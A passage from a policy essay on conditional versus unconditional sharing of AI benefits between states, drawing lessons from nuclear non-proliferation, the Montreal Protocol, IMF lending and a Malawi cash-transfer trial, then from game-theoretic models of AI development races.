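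The treaty has survived these complaints, but they have made it hard to improve. The parties' review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that single regional issues had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) still found divisions in *The fault lines that persist six months on* over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original exchange.

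Supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can point to how few countries have nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do now. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. However, many members never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection. These countries gave up little by joining, and they might have stayed without nuclear weapons anyway.

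### When governments tried to use the benefits as leverage

In 1975 South Korea was planning to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for weapons. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger both American financing for a power reactor and the alliance between the two countries. South Korea cancelled the plant early the next year. This is one of the clearest cases in which conditions on nuclear help seem to have changed a government's plans. But the alliance protected South Korea from an invasion by the North, and the threat of losing the reactor loan would probably not have been enough by itself.

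A 1994 agreement with North Korea was closer to a simple exchange. North Korea froze its plutonium production under inspection, and the United States promised to arrange two power reactors by about 2003 and half a million tonnes of fuel oil a year in the meantime. The freeze lasted eight years. But the reactors fell far behind schedule, and by 2002 American officials had concluded that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to the bomb. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Each side could say the other had failed to deliver. Still, an eight-year pause might be a good result for an AI agreement if governments used the time well.

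Iran's case shows how little leverage a small benefit can give. In December 2006 the UN Security Council restricted the IAEA's technical aid to Iran because Iran would not suspend enrichment. The agency then froze or limited 22 of its 55 projects there, and Iran kept enriching. A few million dollars of technical aid mattered less to Iran's leaders than a programme they considered vital to the country's security and pride. But the council exempted aid for food, farming, medicine and safety, so governments were able to punish a state over nuclear technology without cutting off medical aid to its patients. A frontier state would have to spare patients in the same way in the tuberculosis case.

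Inspections had serious gaps too. IAEA staff regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s but missed a large secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger inspection agreement that covers undeclared sites, but countries can choose whether to sign it. Audits of registered chips could likewise miss chips that were never registered.

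### Whether peaceful help fed weapons programmes

Withdrawing help may not restrain a government, but giving it may make matters worse. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. A government that already has reactors and trained physicists can build a bomb more cheaply and quickly, so it is more tempted to do so when a neighbour becomes dangerous. The pattern extended to help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

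A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help. Suppose 100 countries sign cooperation agreements, ten of them secretly hoping for weapons, while another 100 want neither help nor weapons. All ten weapons programmes would be in countries that received help, even if the help made no difference. Fuhrmann also used case studies, which can show whether a government's interest in weapons came before or after the help. But only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few disputed cases can change the result. Counting agreements is also a rough way to measure help, since some led to working reactors and others to very little.

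*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is a reply to Fuhrmann in the same journal. Kroenig had separately found that countries were more likely to acquire the bomb if they had received especially sensitive help, such as weapon designs, large amounts of bomb-grade material, or plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. If this kind of help causes most of the danger, suppliers could refuse it and still provide training and research reactors.

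Other researchers doubt that civilian programmes lead to weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller accepts that nuclear energy gives a country more technical ability to build weapons, but argues that it also draws outside attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to discover, and leaves the country with more to lose from sanctions. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, argues that international cooperation can even weaken a developing country's capacity to build weapons, partly because scientists with foreign training and contacts can leave for better jobs abroad.

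In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's technical cooperation, the part of the bargain that most resembles AI benefit sharing. This help reaches countries through an international body with a mandate to prevent weapons use. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The objection about governments that already wanted a bomb applies here too. Still, the link makes sense, because skills in handling nuclear material are much more useful to a weapons programme than a radiotherapy machine.

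The evidence is therefore consistent with civilian help sometimes increasing the danger, particularly when it includes sensitive technology. There is much less evidence that help alone restrains governments. Even in Miller's account, restraint depends on other countries noticing a weapons programme and being willing to impose sanctions.

For AI, this is a reason to distinguish between kinds of benefit. A model that only reads chest X-rays is like the radiotherapy machine. A large cluster of chips is more like an enrichment plant, because its owner can switch it from running a hospital's software to training a new model. Fuhrmann's finding about trained scientists probably matters less for AI, because a good programmer today can learn a great deal about training models from published papers and open code, whereas a nuclear engineer in 1965 could learn many things only from a foreign laboratory.

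### Paying to protect the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. They rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFCs, and they later decided to eliminate them. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years.

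The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them, then stop selling CFCs to them, and later stop buying products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the protocol could therefore lose customers for its refrigerators as well as its supply of CFCs. The restrictions also discouraged companies from moving their factories to countries without limits. AI developers might similarly move training runs to a compute haven. But a country that proved it was meeting the limits could avoid the restrictions without joining, so the condition was closely tied to the danger to the ozone layer.

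China and India were planning to make many more refrigerators and refused to join the Montreal Protocol on its original terms. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which would pay the extra costs that developing countries incurred by replacing the chemicals the protocol restricted. A refrigerator factory could claim for new foam-making equipment that it needed only because of the protocol, but not for an extension it would have built anyway. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and another $80 million would be available if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

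By the early 2020s the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund had approved roughly $4 billion in projects. Every UN member state belongs to the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. Rich countries had almost entirely stopped producing CFCs for their own use by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

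A sceptic could argue that countries cut CFCs mainly because substitutes were becoming available. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them, and stood to profit from selling replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that year that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and prevent harm worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly deaths from skin cancer over many decades. By the same estimate, the United States would have avoided about $1.4 trillion in harm by cutting its own emissions even if no other country had joined. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s looked like what they would have chosen without a treaty.

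This is a good explanation of what rich countries did, but it is less convincing for China and India. If switching had been cheap enough for them, they would have had no reason to hold out for a fund, although they may have exaggerated their reluctance in order to get better terms. The treaty also helped make the substitutes cheap, because companies had more reason to invest in them once they knew the CFC market would disappear. The effect of the money is harder to separate from that of the trade restrictions, since both were in place when most developing countries joined.

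The fund attached conditions to its money. Later agreements paid countries in instalments as they made their cuts, and deducted money for every tonne above the limit. But seven developed and seven developing countries ran the fund together, and a contested decision needed a majority in each group. The protocol also recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology, so a donor could not easily withhold the money and then blame the recipient for missing its target.

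The treaty members generally responded to breaches by helping the country comply. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, they supported further assistance under an agreed timetable, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012. Researchers used air measurements to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, although China had received money from the fund to eliminate this chemical. Emissions fell quickly after the discovery.

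Monitoring succeeded in that case because CFCs mix into the air, where scientists can measure them from another country without entering a factory. AI has no close equivalent, since a hidden training run releases nothing so distinctive.

An AI equivalent of the CFC substitutes may be even harder to find. A refrigerator without CFCs cools food just as well, so a country that gave up CFCs lost neither refrigeration nor military strength. A country that accepts a strict compute limit has no comparable substitute for what it gives up. A condition that only requires better locks on a data centre is much closer to the ozone case.

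### Loans that continued despite broken promises

From the 1980s, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made many loans conditional on economic reforms, such as reducing budget deficits or selling state companies. *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work* (Svensson, 2003) studied about 200 reform programmes to see whether lenders paid less to governments that broke their promises. It found no relationship between a government's reform effort and the share of the promised money it received while it was supposed to be carrying out the reforms.

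Aid agencies usually allocate a sum to a country first and decide later whether to pay it out. If the official in charge withholds the money, nobody else can readily use it, and the agency may get a smaller budget the following year. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, cites interviews at the Swedish aid agency Sida in which only 2% of staff said that promotions depended on how well their projects had performed. Many of Sida's country departments made as much as 40% of a year's payments in the last two months of the budget cycle.

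Svensson proposed making countries compete for aid. Suppose a donor sets aside $100 million for each of two countries. Svensson would have it commit $200 million to the pair and divide the money according to which country had reformed more. The donor could then cut one country's share and still spend its whole budget, because the money would go to the other. Recipients might defeat the scheme by agreeing with each other to reform little, and aid managers might resist it because they would lose some discretion. It would also be a bad way to distribute urgent medical help, because patients in the country that reformed less would lose out.

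The same reasoning suggests that the problem may be smaller for the newest AI chips than lenders' weak record implies. If a frontier state withholds 10,000 chips from one buyer, the manufacturer can sell them to another, so withholding them is much easier than leaving a grant unspent. But the problem could return if officials who run an export programme want to report high sales, just as aid officials want to report high spending.

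Donor budgets are only part of the explanation. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone, 2004) used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to study what happened after the IMF suspended a loan. The IMF suspended loans fairly often, usually automatically when a country missed a target. But its executive board, on which the United States, Britain and France have a large say, decided when to resume lending and could relax the original terms. Political connections influenced those decisions much more than the economic targets in the agreement did.

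Stone's best estimate is that moving from the highest level of American aid in Africa to the lowest lengthened the average suspension from less than six months to almost 24. Membership of the CFA franc zone, a currency union of mostly former French colonies, shortened suspensions by almost 17 months. Commonwealth membership shortened them by about a year, though the plausible range is from two weeks to two years. Countries that usually voted with France at the United Nations returned to good standing much sooner than others.

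The length of a suspension can determine whether a government complies with a loan's conditions. If the loan is worth $1 million a month to the government and breaking the conditions would save it $10 million, a six-month suspension would cost it $6 million, so it does better by breaking them. A 24-month suspension would cost it $24 million, so it complies. Stone found that countries with influential friends broke their agreements more often, which led to more frequent but shorter suspensions.

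These are statistical associations, and Stone could not assign patrons to countries at random. Large countries might receive both more American aid and gentler treatment, but the size of a country's financial stake in the IMF did not explain how long its suspensions lasted. Members of the franc zone and the Commonwealth might have returned sooner because they had better economic policies, but better policies should also have led to fewer suspensions, and these countries had more. Stone argues, more plausibly, that donor governments wanted the IMF to be strict in general but kept making exceptions for countries they cared about.

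This matters for AI because the recipients most able to cause harm are also likely to have influential allies. The UAE, a likely compute haven, is an important American partner, while Malawi has little influence. If frontier states behaved as the IMF's main donors did, they would be stricter with Malawi than with the UAE, which would be unfair and also ineffective, since a breach by the UAE would matter more for safety.

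Stone recommended making the IMF more independent of its leading members. An international AI agency would need similar protection, because judging breaches impartially would achieve little if a frontier state could then restore a friendly government's chips. Some critics of the IMF reject this remedy because they think the IMF's conditions harm growth and the poor, and that enforcing them more strictly would do more damage. Svensson also found that reform depended largely on a country's own politics and institutions, so even a strict lender might not have brought about much reform.

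A lender's threat is weaker when the borrower has other sources of money. Svensson reports that the median recipient country had 23 official donors in 2000. Under the Marshall Plan after the Second World War, by contrast, European countries had one donor, the United States. That plan's success also owed much to Europe's skilled workers and capable governments, so it is weak evidence for relying on one donor.

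### Cash with and without conditions in Malawi

Historical cases rarely show what would have happened if a donor had given the same benefit unconditionally. *Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) reports a trial in Malawi that tested this directly. The trial followed 2,284 unmarried girls and young women aged 13 to 22 who were in school when it began. Researchers randomly assigned 161 areas to receive conditional cash, unconditional cash or nothing. Payments averaged about $10 a month per household for two years. In the conditional group, a household missed its next payment if the girl attended less than 80% of school days in a month, but payments resumed once her attendance improved.

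Conditional cash worked better for schooling. Unconditional cash reduced dropping out by only 43% as much as conditional cash did, and only the conditional group scored significantly higher on tests than girls who received no money. But unconditional cash did much more to reduce marriage and pregnancy. By the end of the trial, 18% of the girls who received no money had married. Unconditional cash lowered this rate by 7.9 percentage points, while conditional cash made no significant difference. Unconditional cash also lowered the share who had ever been pregnant by 6.7 points, or about a quarter.

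The difference came from girls who dropped out. The unconditional programme kept paying them, which seems to have reduced the financial pressure to marry, while the conditional programme stopped. Baird and colleagues roughly estimate that 61% of the girls would have stayed in school with unconditional cash, another 8% would have stayed only if the cash was conditional, and 31% would have left either way. The condition therefore kept the 8% in school but cut off the 31%, who were also the girls most at risk of early marriage.

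The trial also shows that compliance can be hard to measure. Many girls told interviewers that they were enrolled when their teachers said they were not, and this was more common in the unconditional group. Unconditional cash therefore seemed to work better for enrolment according to the girls, but worse according to their teachers. In the conditional group, the smallest payment of $5 a month kept as many girls in school as the larger ones.

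3ie's *Cash and change*, a replication study, confirmed the main result on marriage and pregnancy, although some of the original data were unavailable. *When the Money Runs Out* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2019) found that the reductions in marriage, pregnancy and HIV infection from unconditional cash had disappeared two years after the payments ended, and that many of the girls had married soon after losing the money. However, children born to recipients during the programme were taller for their age, so temporary help at the right time may have had a lasting effect.

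Conditional cash had lasting effects on education, marriage and childbearing among a separate group of girls who had left school before the trial. But all the payments offered to that group were conditional, so we can't tell whether the condition or the money caused these effects.

Conditions on AI benefits would not necessarily work as they did in Malawi. The charity that ran the payments had no military base to protect and no competitor ready to pay the same households. It could check attendance at a local school, and a family could not threaten to retaliate if it lost $10. A government, by contrast, can hide its breaches from inspectors, find another supplier or persuade a powerful ally to intervene. The trial also averaged results over thousands of girls, while the success of an AI agreement might depend on two or three governments.

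The conditions also have different purposes. Going to school mainly benefits the girl, so cutting off her payment is hard to justify if it leaves her worse off. Safety conditions are meant to protect people in other countries, so their benefits could outweigh a loss to the recipient.

A programme that reports only how many recipients complied leaves out what happened to those it cut off. In Malawi, these were often girls whose families could not keep them in school. This finding may still apply to an AI agreement, because it depends on how conditions work and not on how households behave. The people cut off could include patients whose government hid AI chips.

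### Comparing the records

In all these international bargains, providers found it hard to use the loss of benefits as a punishment. The IMF's members relented when the country was a friend, Iran did not change course when it lost technical aid, and the ozone treaty's members usually preferred to help a country that had missed its target. The ozone treaty succeeded anyway because its members paid countries for the cost of complying instead of relying mainly on that threat, so a government that took the money and met its limits lost little.

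The benefits also had different effects on the danger each bargain was meant to reduce. Nuclear assistance can leave a country better able to build a bomb, which makes a broken promise more dangerous. The Multilateral Fund paid factories to replace their CFC equipment and usually required them to destroy the old machines. Even if a government lost interest in the treaty, its factories would have had to buy new machines to use CFCs again. Loans for economic reform fall in between, since a government could spend the money on almost anything.

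The bargains also differed in what rich countries required of themselves. Rich countries cut CFCs before developing countries had to, so it was hard to accuse them of holding others back. The five nuclear powers kept their weapons, and countries without them have complained about this for more than 50 years. The governments with the most influence over the IMF seldom had to borrow from it, so its conditions fell mainly on others.

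Most current AI proposals look more like the nuclear bargain than the ozone one. The frontier states would keep developing the technology they want others to limit, and the chips they offer could help a recipient break its promise. These states could come closer to the ozone model by limiting their own companies first and by paying for things that make AI safer whatever the recipient later decides. For example, guards, secure servers and trained inspectors would help protect a data centre from theft, but a government that left the agreement could not use them to train a more powerful model.

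## What safety remains when benefits are shared without conditions

A frontier state that pays for guards and secure servers gains some safety whatever the recipient does later. It could go further and share AI's benefits without asking governments for anything in return. It would give up the audits, compute limits and treaty signatures it might have obtained in exchange, though it could still regulate its own companies. But sharing can itself make the world safer. Countries that expect some of the winner's gains have less reason to race recklessly, and tools that stop cyberattacks or epidemics abroad protect people at home. Generosity now may also make the state's later promises more believable and its proposed rules more acceptable.

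### Making a lost race less costly

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

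A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the other teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A government that expected to end up poor and defenceless after a rival's victory would have high enmity even if it felt no hatred. A believable promise of a share in the rival's gains would lower that enmity.

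In one version of the model, no team knows how capable any of them is. A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, and the higher its enmity, the more it values winning. But if it wins, it is also more likely to cause a disaster. These effects balance when the safety level is

μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team could have. With two teams and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% if e is 1, 50% if e is 0.5, and zero if e is 0.25 or less. Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity reduced the danger in the other versions too, and they mention sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to lower it.

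Fear of disaster may not be enough to restrain the sides racing to deploy AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would harm both sides whoever caused it, so that harm cancels out when each side compares deploying first with being beaten. The choice then depends on the difference between winning and losing, which benefit sharing would reduce.

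A little experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Their choices also depended on their opponent's last move. A game is weak evidence about governments, but the result fits the idea that the prospect of losing causes some of the recklessness.

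### How large a guaranteed share would have to be

Imagine two rival states competing for a prize worth 100. The winner must give the loser a fraction s of it, whatever the loser did during the race. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that cuts corners on safety raises its chance to 70%, but expects to lose 10 from accidents.

The winner keeps 100(1 − s) and the loser gets 100s, so winning is worth 100(1 − 2s) more than losing. Cutting corners makes winning 20 percentage points more likely, which is worth 20(1 − 2s). This exceeds the accident penalty of 10 when s is below 0.25. A state that expects at least a quarter of the prize if it loses therefore has no reason to cut corners.

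If the loser gets only 20%, unconditional sharing fails to keep states careful, because cutting corners gains a state 12 before accidents and accidents lose it 10. With a condition added, a loser that cut corners forfeits its share if the winner finds out, which happens 80% of the time. A careful state still expects 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50. A state that cuts corners expects 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 57.2 before accidents. The gain of 7.2 is less than the 10 it would lose to accidents, so the state stays careful.

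| Loser's share of the prize | Gain from cutting corners, unconditional share | Gain from cutting corners, conditional share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 16 | 13.6 |
| 20% | 12 | 7.2 |
| 25% | 10 | 4 |
| 30% | 8 | 0.8 |

Sharing about 16% of the prize is enough to keep both states careful if the sharing is conditional, compared with 25% if it is unconditional. The winner can therefore get the same safety without inspecting anyone by giving away about another 9% of the prize.

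The condition has weaknesses that the table leaves out. It punishes only losers, so a state that cuts corners and wins keeps its 80. The winner would also have a financial reason to accuse the loser of recklessness. If it wrongly withheld the share from more than 28% of careful losers, cutting corners would be profitable again. An unconditional share gives the winner fewer excuses to withhold it, but it also depends on the winner keeping its word. If both states think there is only a 60% chance that the winner will hand over a promised 30%, the promise has the same effect as a guaranteed 18%, which is too little.

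The loser's share also has to be larger when cutting corners gives a bigger advantage. If cutting corners raised the chance of winning to 90%, the loser would need at least 37.5% of the prize. This is consistent with the finding in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

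Sharing on this scale might still be in both states' interests. Suppose each state's accidents also reduce the other's payoff by 10. Without sharing, both cut corners, each still has a 50% chance of winning, and each expects 50 − 20 = 30. If the loser is guaranteed a quarter, both can stay careful and expect 50.

But a quarter of the gains from winning an AI race is a lot to ask of rich countries, most of which miss even the UN's target for foreign aid. The argument also applies only to countries that might race. To slow the race, the United States would have to promise a large share to China. Subsidizing clinics in Malawi would not slow it, however much the patients needed the money.

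### Promising a share before anyone has won

A company gives up less by promising to share its profits before it knows whether it will win than after it has won. This is part of the appeal of the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Companies that sign it pledge in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits they make from AI. Each company probably expects never to earn such profits, so the promise costs it little when it signs.

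O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the clause mainly for fairness. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model to see whether it would also make companies more careful. The winner donates a fraction of its prize, and all the companies put some value on the causes that receive the money. Losing is therefore less bad for a company, which has the same effect as lower enmity.

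When two companies know each other's capabilities, with enmity (e) at 0.5 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster in the model is about 23%. If both pledge half of any windfall to causes they value 60% as much as winning the prize themselves, their effective enmity falls to 0.31 and the chance of disaster to about 15%. If they pledge the whole windfall, neither gains anything by beating the other, and the danger disappears. Bova and colleagues calculate that both companies would still be better off than without the pledge, because a disaster would have left them with nothing.

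The valuation of 60% is hard to believe, because few shareholders would value a dollar given to malaria research at 60 cents. A foreign government might care even less about an American company's donations unless its own people received some of them. The clause in this model also takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single company in another country could block it. That condition applies to the developers, so recipients of the donations would still not have to do anything in return.

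Bova and colleagues argue that companies would rarely want to withdraw from the clause as they learned who was ahead, since even the leader benefits when others stop pressing it to cut corners. This is plausible while the race continues. But once the winner has a safe and profitable system, the clause can't make that system any safer, and paying is only a cost. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worried that a company with a large enough windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If the company gave away some of its shares before the race ended, the promise would be more believable, because the recipients would already own part of whatever it later earned.

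### A newer estimate

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize. The model follows three laboratories from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster laboratories are more likely to win a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's final value. A catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy the value of all three.

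When the laboratories race, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a lottery decided who got the prize, so that speed no longer helped, the chance would fall to 12%. A rule that set one pace for all three laboratories would lower it to 6%. Splitting the prize equally should have the same effect as the lottery, since each laboratory would expect a third of it either way. By the same reasoning, splitting only half of the prize equally would halve the reward for speed, which leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe in Gan's calibration.

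These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at the speed assumed in that scenario. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the competition closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with over 90% in the main case. If each laboratory already had to count all the danger it created, removing the competition would account for only 39% of the gap.

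Gan's model supports the idea that sharing the prize can make a race much safer without any inspections. But its laboratories have no foreign competitors, and sharing only part of the prize leaves a lot of danger. A speed limit on all laboratories also does better than even an equal split, because laboratories that share the prize still ignore most of the harm they could do to each other.

### Tools that protect the giver too

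In May 2017 the WannaCry cyberattack spread to computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across Britain. It exploited a flaw in Windows, using a technique that the US National Security Agency had developed and thieves had stolen. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw two months earlier. During the attack it also released one for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, to anyone who wanted it. Each patched computer was one fewer from which the attack could spread, so Microsoft had no reason to make the patch conditional on a government's position on cybersecurity treaties.

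An AI system could find and repair software flaws for a ministry with few security engineers. Dennis and colleagues add that AI can search public health data for early signs of dangerous diseases. They also mention a precedent for sharing between rivals. The United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, because a collision could endanger everyone's satellites.

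Withholding defensive tools such as outbreak detection as a punishment would hurt the provider. If a country's government refused an audit and a frontier state cut off the country's outbreak detection in response, a new virus could spread there for weeks before anyone abroad noticed. Enforcing a condition on a defensive tool therefore reduces safety.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* why a frontier state might pay for such protection even if nobody else contributes. A *public good* is something that one country can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from any of them. Countries usually spend too little on such goods because each can benefit from what others spend. But if a detection network costs the United States $2 billion a year and reduces its own expected losses from epidemics by $5 billion, the United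 States should pay for it even if no other country does.

The skill of finding flaws in software is as useful for attacking it as for defending it, and Blomquist and colleagues note more generally that sharing advances in safety can also spread risky capabilities. A provider can reduce this danger by sharing fixes for the flaws instead of the model that found them. But attackers can study a fix to learn what was wrong, and then attack people who have not installed it. Many victims of the WannaCry attack had not installed Microsoft's fix, so a country may need engineers to install fixes as much as it needs the fixes themselves.

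Governments also have to act on what the tools find. South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and many countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. A government that remembers this might keep quiet about the next outbreak, even if it has an excellent detection system.

Making a dangerous technology safer can encourage people to use it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found this in a model of two states that choose when to deploy a powerful technology and how risky a version to use. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states avoid the riskiest version if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research lowers that chance below about 17%, they always use it, and the overall danger rises. Further improvements eventually make the world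 safer. This is a reason for caution about sharing small advances in the safety of AI weapons, but it hardly applies to repairing a hospital computer, since the computer's flaw wasn't deterring any government from dangerous behaviour.

### Making later promises believable

A frontier state may one day want to promise a rival a large share of AI's gains if the rival slows down. The rival will look at whether the state kept smaller promises. The state can build that record now by sharing benefits without conditions, before it needs the rival to trust the larger promise.

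Suppose a recipient thinks there is a 50% chance that a provider is reliable and always delivers. An unreliable provider would deliver a promised benefit only 60% of the time. After three deliveries in a row, the recipient should be about 82% confident that the provider is reliable. That level of confidence in receiving a promised benefit would be just enough for a government to comply in the earlier model, where it does better by cheating if it puts the chance below 80%.

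The deliveries are good evidence only if an unreliable provider would have been tempted not to make them. If they are so cheap that any provider would make them for the publicity, the recipient should stay at 50%. Handing out free accounts for old models therefore does little to show that a frontier state would keep its grand promises. Paying for a hospital network through a recession would be stronger evidence.

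Even a long and expensive record of giving may not bind the next government. From 2003 the United States spent over $100 billion on a programme to fight HIV abroad, which American officials credit with saving about 25 million lives. In January 2025 a new administration froze foreign aid, and some clinics closed within days even though it soon made an exception for life-saving treatment. A country that had watched those clinics close would have good reason to doubt an American promise meant to last for decades. A reputation for unreliability can also form quickly, so a frontier state that starts giving and then stops may be trusted less than one that never started.

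### Whether generosity makes rules more acceptable

Dennis and colleagues suggest that wider access to AI's benefits could increase support for the safety rules that frontier states want. They give no data on this, and little exists for AI. In global health, governments have withdrawn cooperation when they thought the rewards were unfair. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization around the start of 2007, after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to make a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement that links the sharing of samples to the sharing of vaccines and other benefits.

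The American HIV programme offers some evidence that generosity can win goodwill. The political scientists Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Terence Wood found in 2014 that this aid improved foreign public opinion of the United States. But goodwill may not persuade a government to let another country's inspectors into its data centres. Indonesia's case also ended in an exchange, which suggests that its government wanted a fair deal more than a gift.

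Free benefits also don't give recipients a say in the rules, which many of them are asking for. This safety gain is probably the least certain of those that unconditional sharing might bring.

### More people who could misuse AI

Free access also reaches people who would misuse it. If a programme brought a powerful model to 500 million new users, and one in ten million of them wanted to use it to kill large numbers of people, the model's built-in safeguards would have to stop all 50 of those users.

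Conditions on governments help only a little against attacks by individuals, because signing a treaty does not reveal which citizens are planning them. The provider of a hosted model can close the accounts of suspicious users whether or not their country has signed a treaty.

Sharing is more dangerous when recipients get their own copy of the model. Stafford and colleagues note that thieves who steal a cyberweapon's code have the weapon itself, whereas those who steal the design of a physical weapon still need materials and factories to build it. Model weights are similar to the code, though thieves would also need chips to run them. Requiring recipients to store the weights securely would therefore be useful, and a provider that dropped this condition would be relying on them to do so voluntarily.

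### Drawing a laggard into the race

Sharing can reduce the harm of losing the race to develop AI, but it can also give a country that was behind a better chance of winning. In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states gain technical knowledge over time. Each can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Greater power improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike.

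A lagging state usually waits if it has little chance of winning or could live with the leader's victory. If it catches up, it has a real chance of winning and starts deploying risky technology, which raises the danger to both states. Dennis and colleagues take this as a warning that sharing particular AI technologies could draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. The laggard in the model catches up through its own research, but its incentives would be much the same if the leader had given it the knowledge.

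The result reverses when enmity is high and the laggard is not far behind. It will already gamble on technology it barely understands, because it can't bear to lose and has no safer way to win. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the shared danger falls. Stafford and colleagues compare the two states to runners. A runner far behind gives up, and two running side by side may not want to risk cheating, but one slightly behind may decide that a shortcut is the only hope.

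*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also gives some reason to let a laggard catch up. In its model of two companies, safety research advances at a steady pace while each company chooses how fast to develop AI. In the pattern of behaviour it examines, a company that is behind always races, but companies that are level pause together as long as their systems are not too far ahead of what safety research can handle.

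The effect of sharing therefore depends on who the laggard is. China is only months behind the United States and deeply distrusts it, so helping China catch up might make it less reckless, at least in these models. A friendlier country with a smaller AI programme, such as the UAE, might be content to let American companies win unless someone gave it the means to compete. Stafford and colleagues warn against relying on such reasoning to decide whom to help, and suggest that reducing enmity may be more effective. A frontier state can do that by sharing money or medicine, which do not directly help the laggard's laboratories catch up.

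A new competitor usually adds danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when nobody knows the teams' capabilities and e and μ are both 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. In Gan's calibration, the chance is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. Most countries that receive benefits will never run a frontier laboratory, but a few large clusters of chips in the wrong places could add one or two laboratories.

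Publishing everything could in principle remove the reason to race. If all the laboratories in Gan's model published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real laboratories publish late and keep some work private, so they still have a reason to race. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

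### Free riding and lost bargaining power

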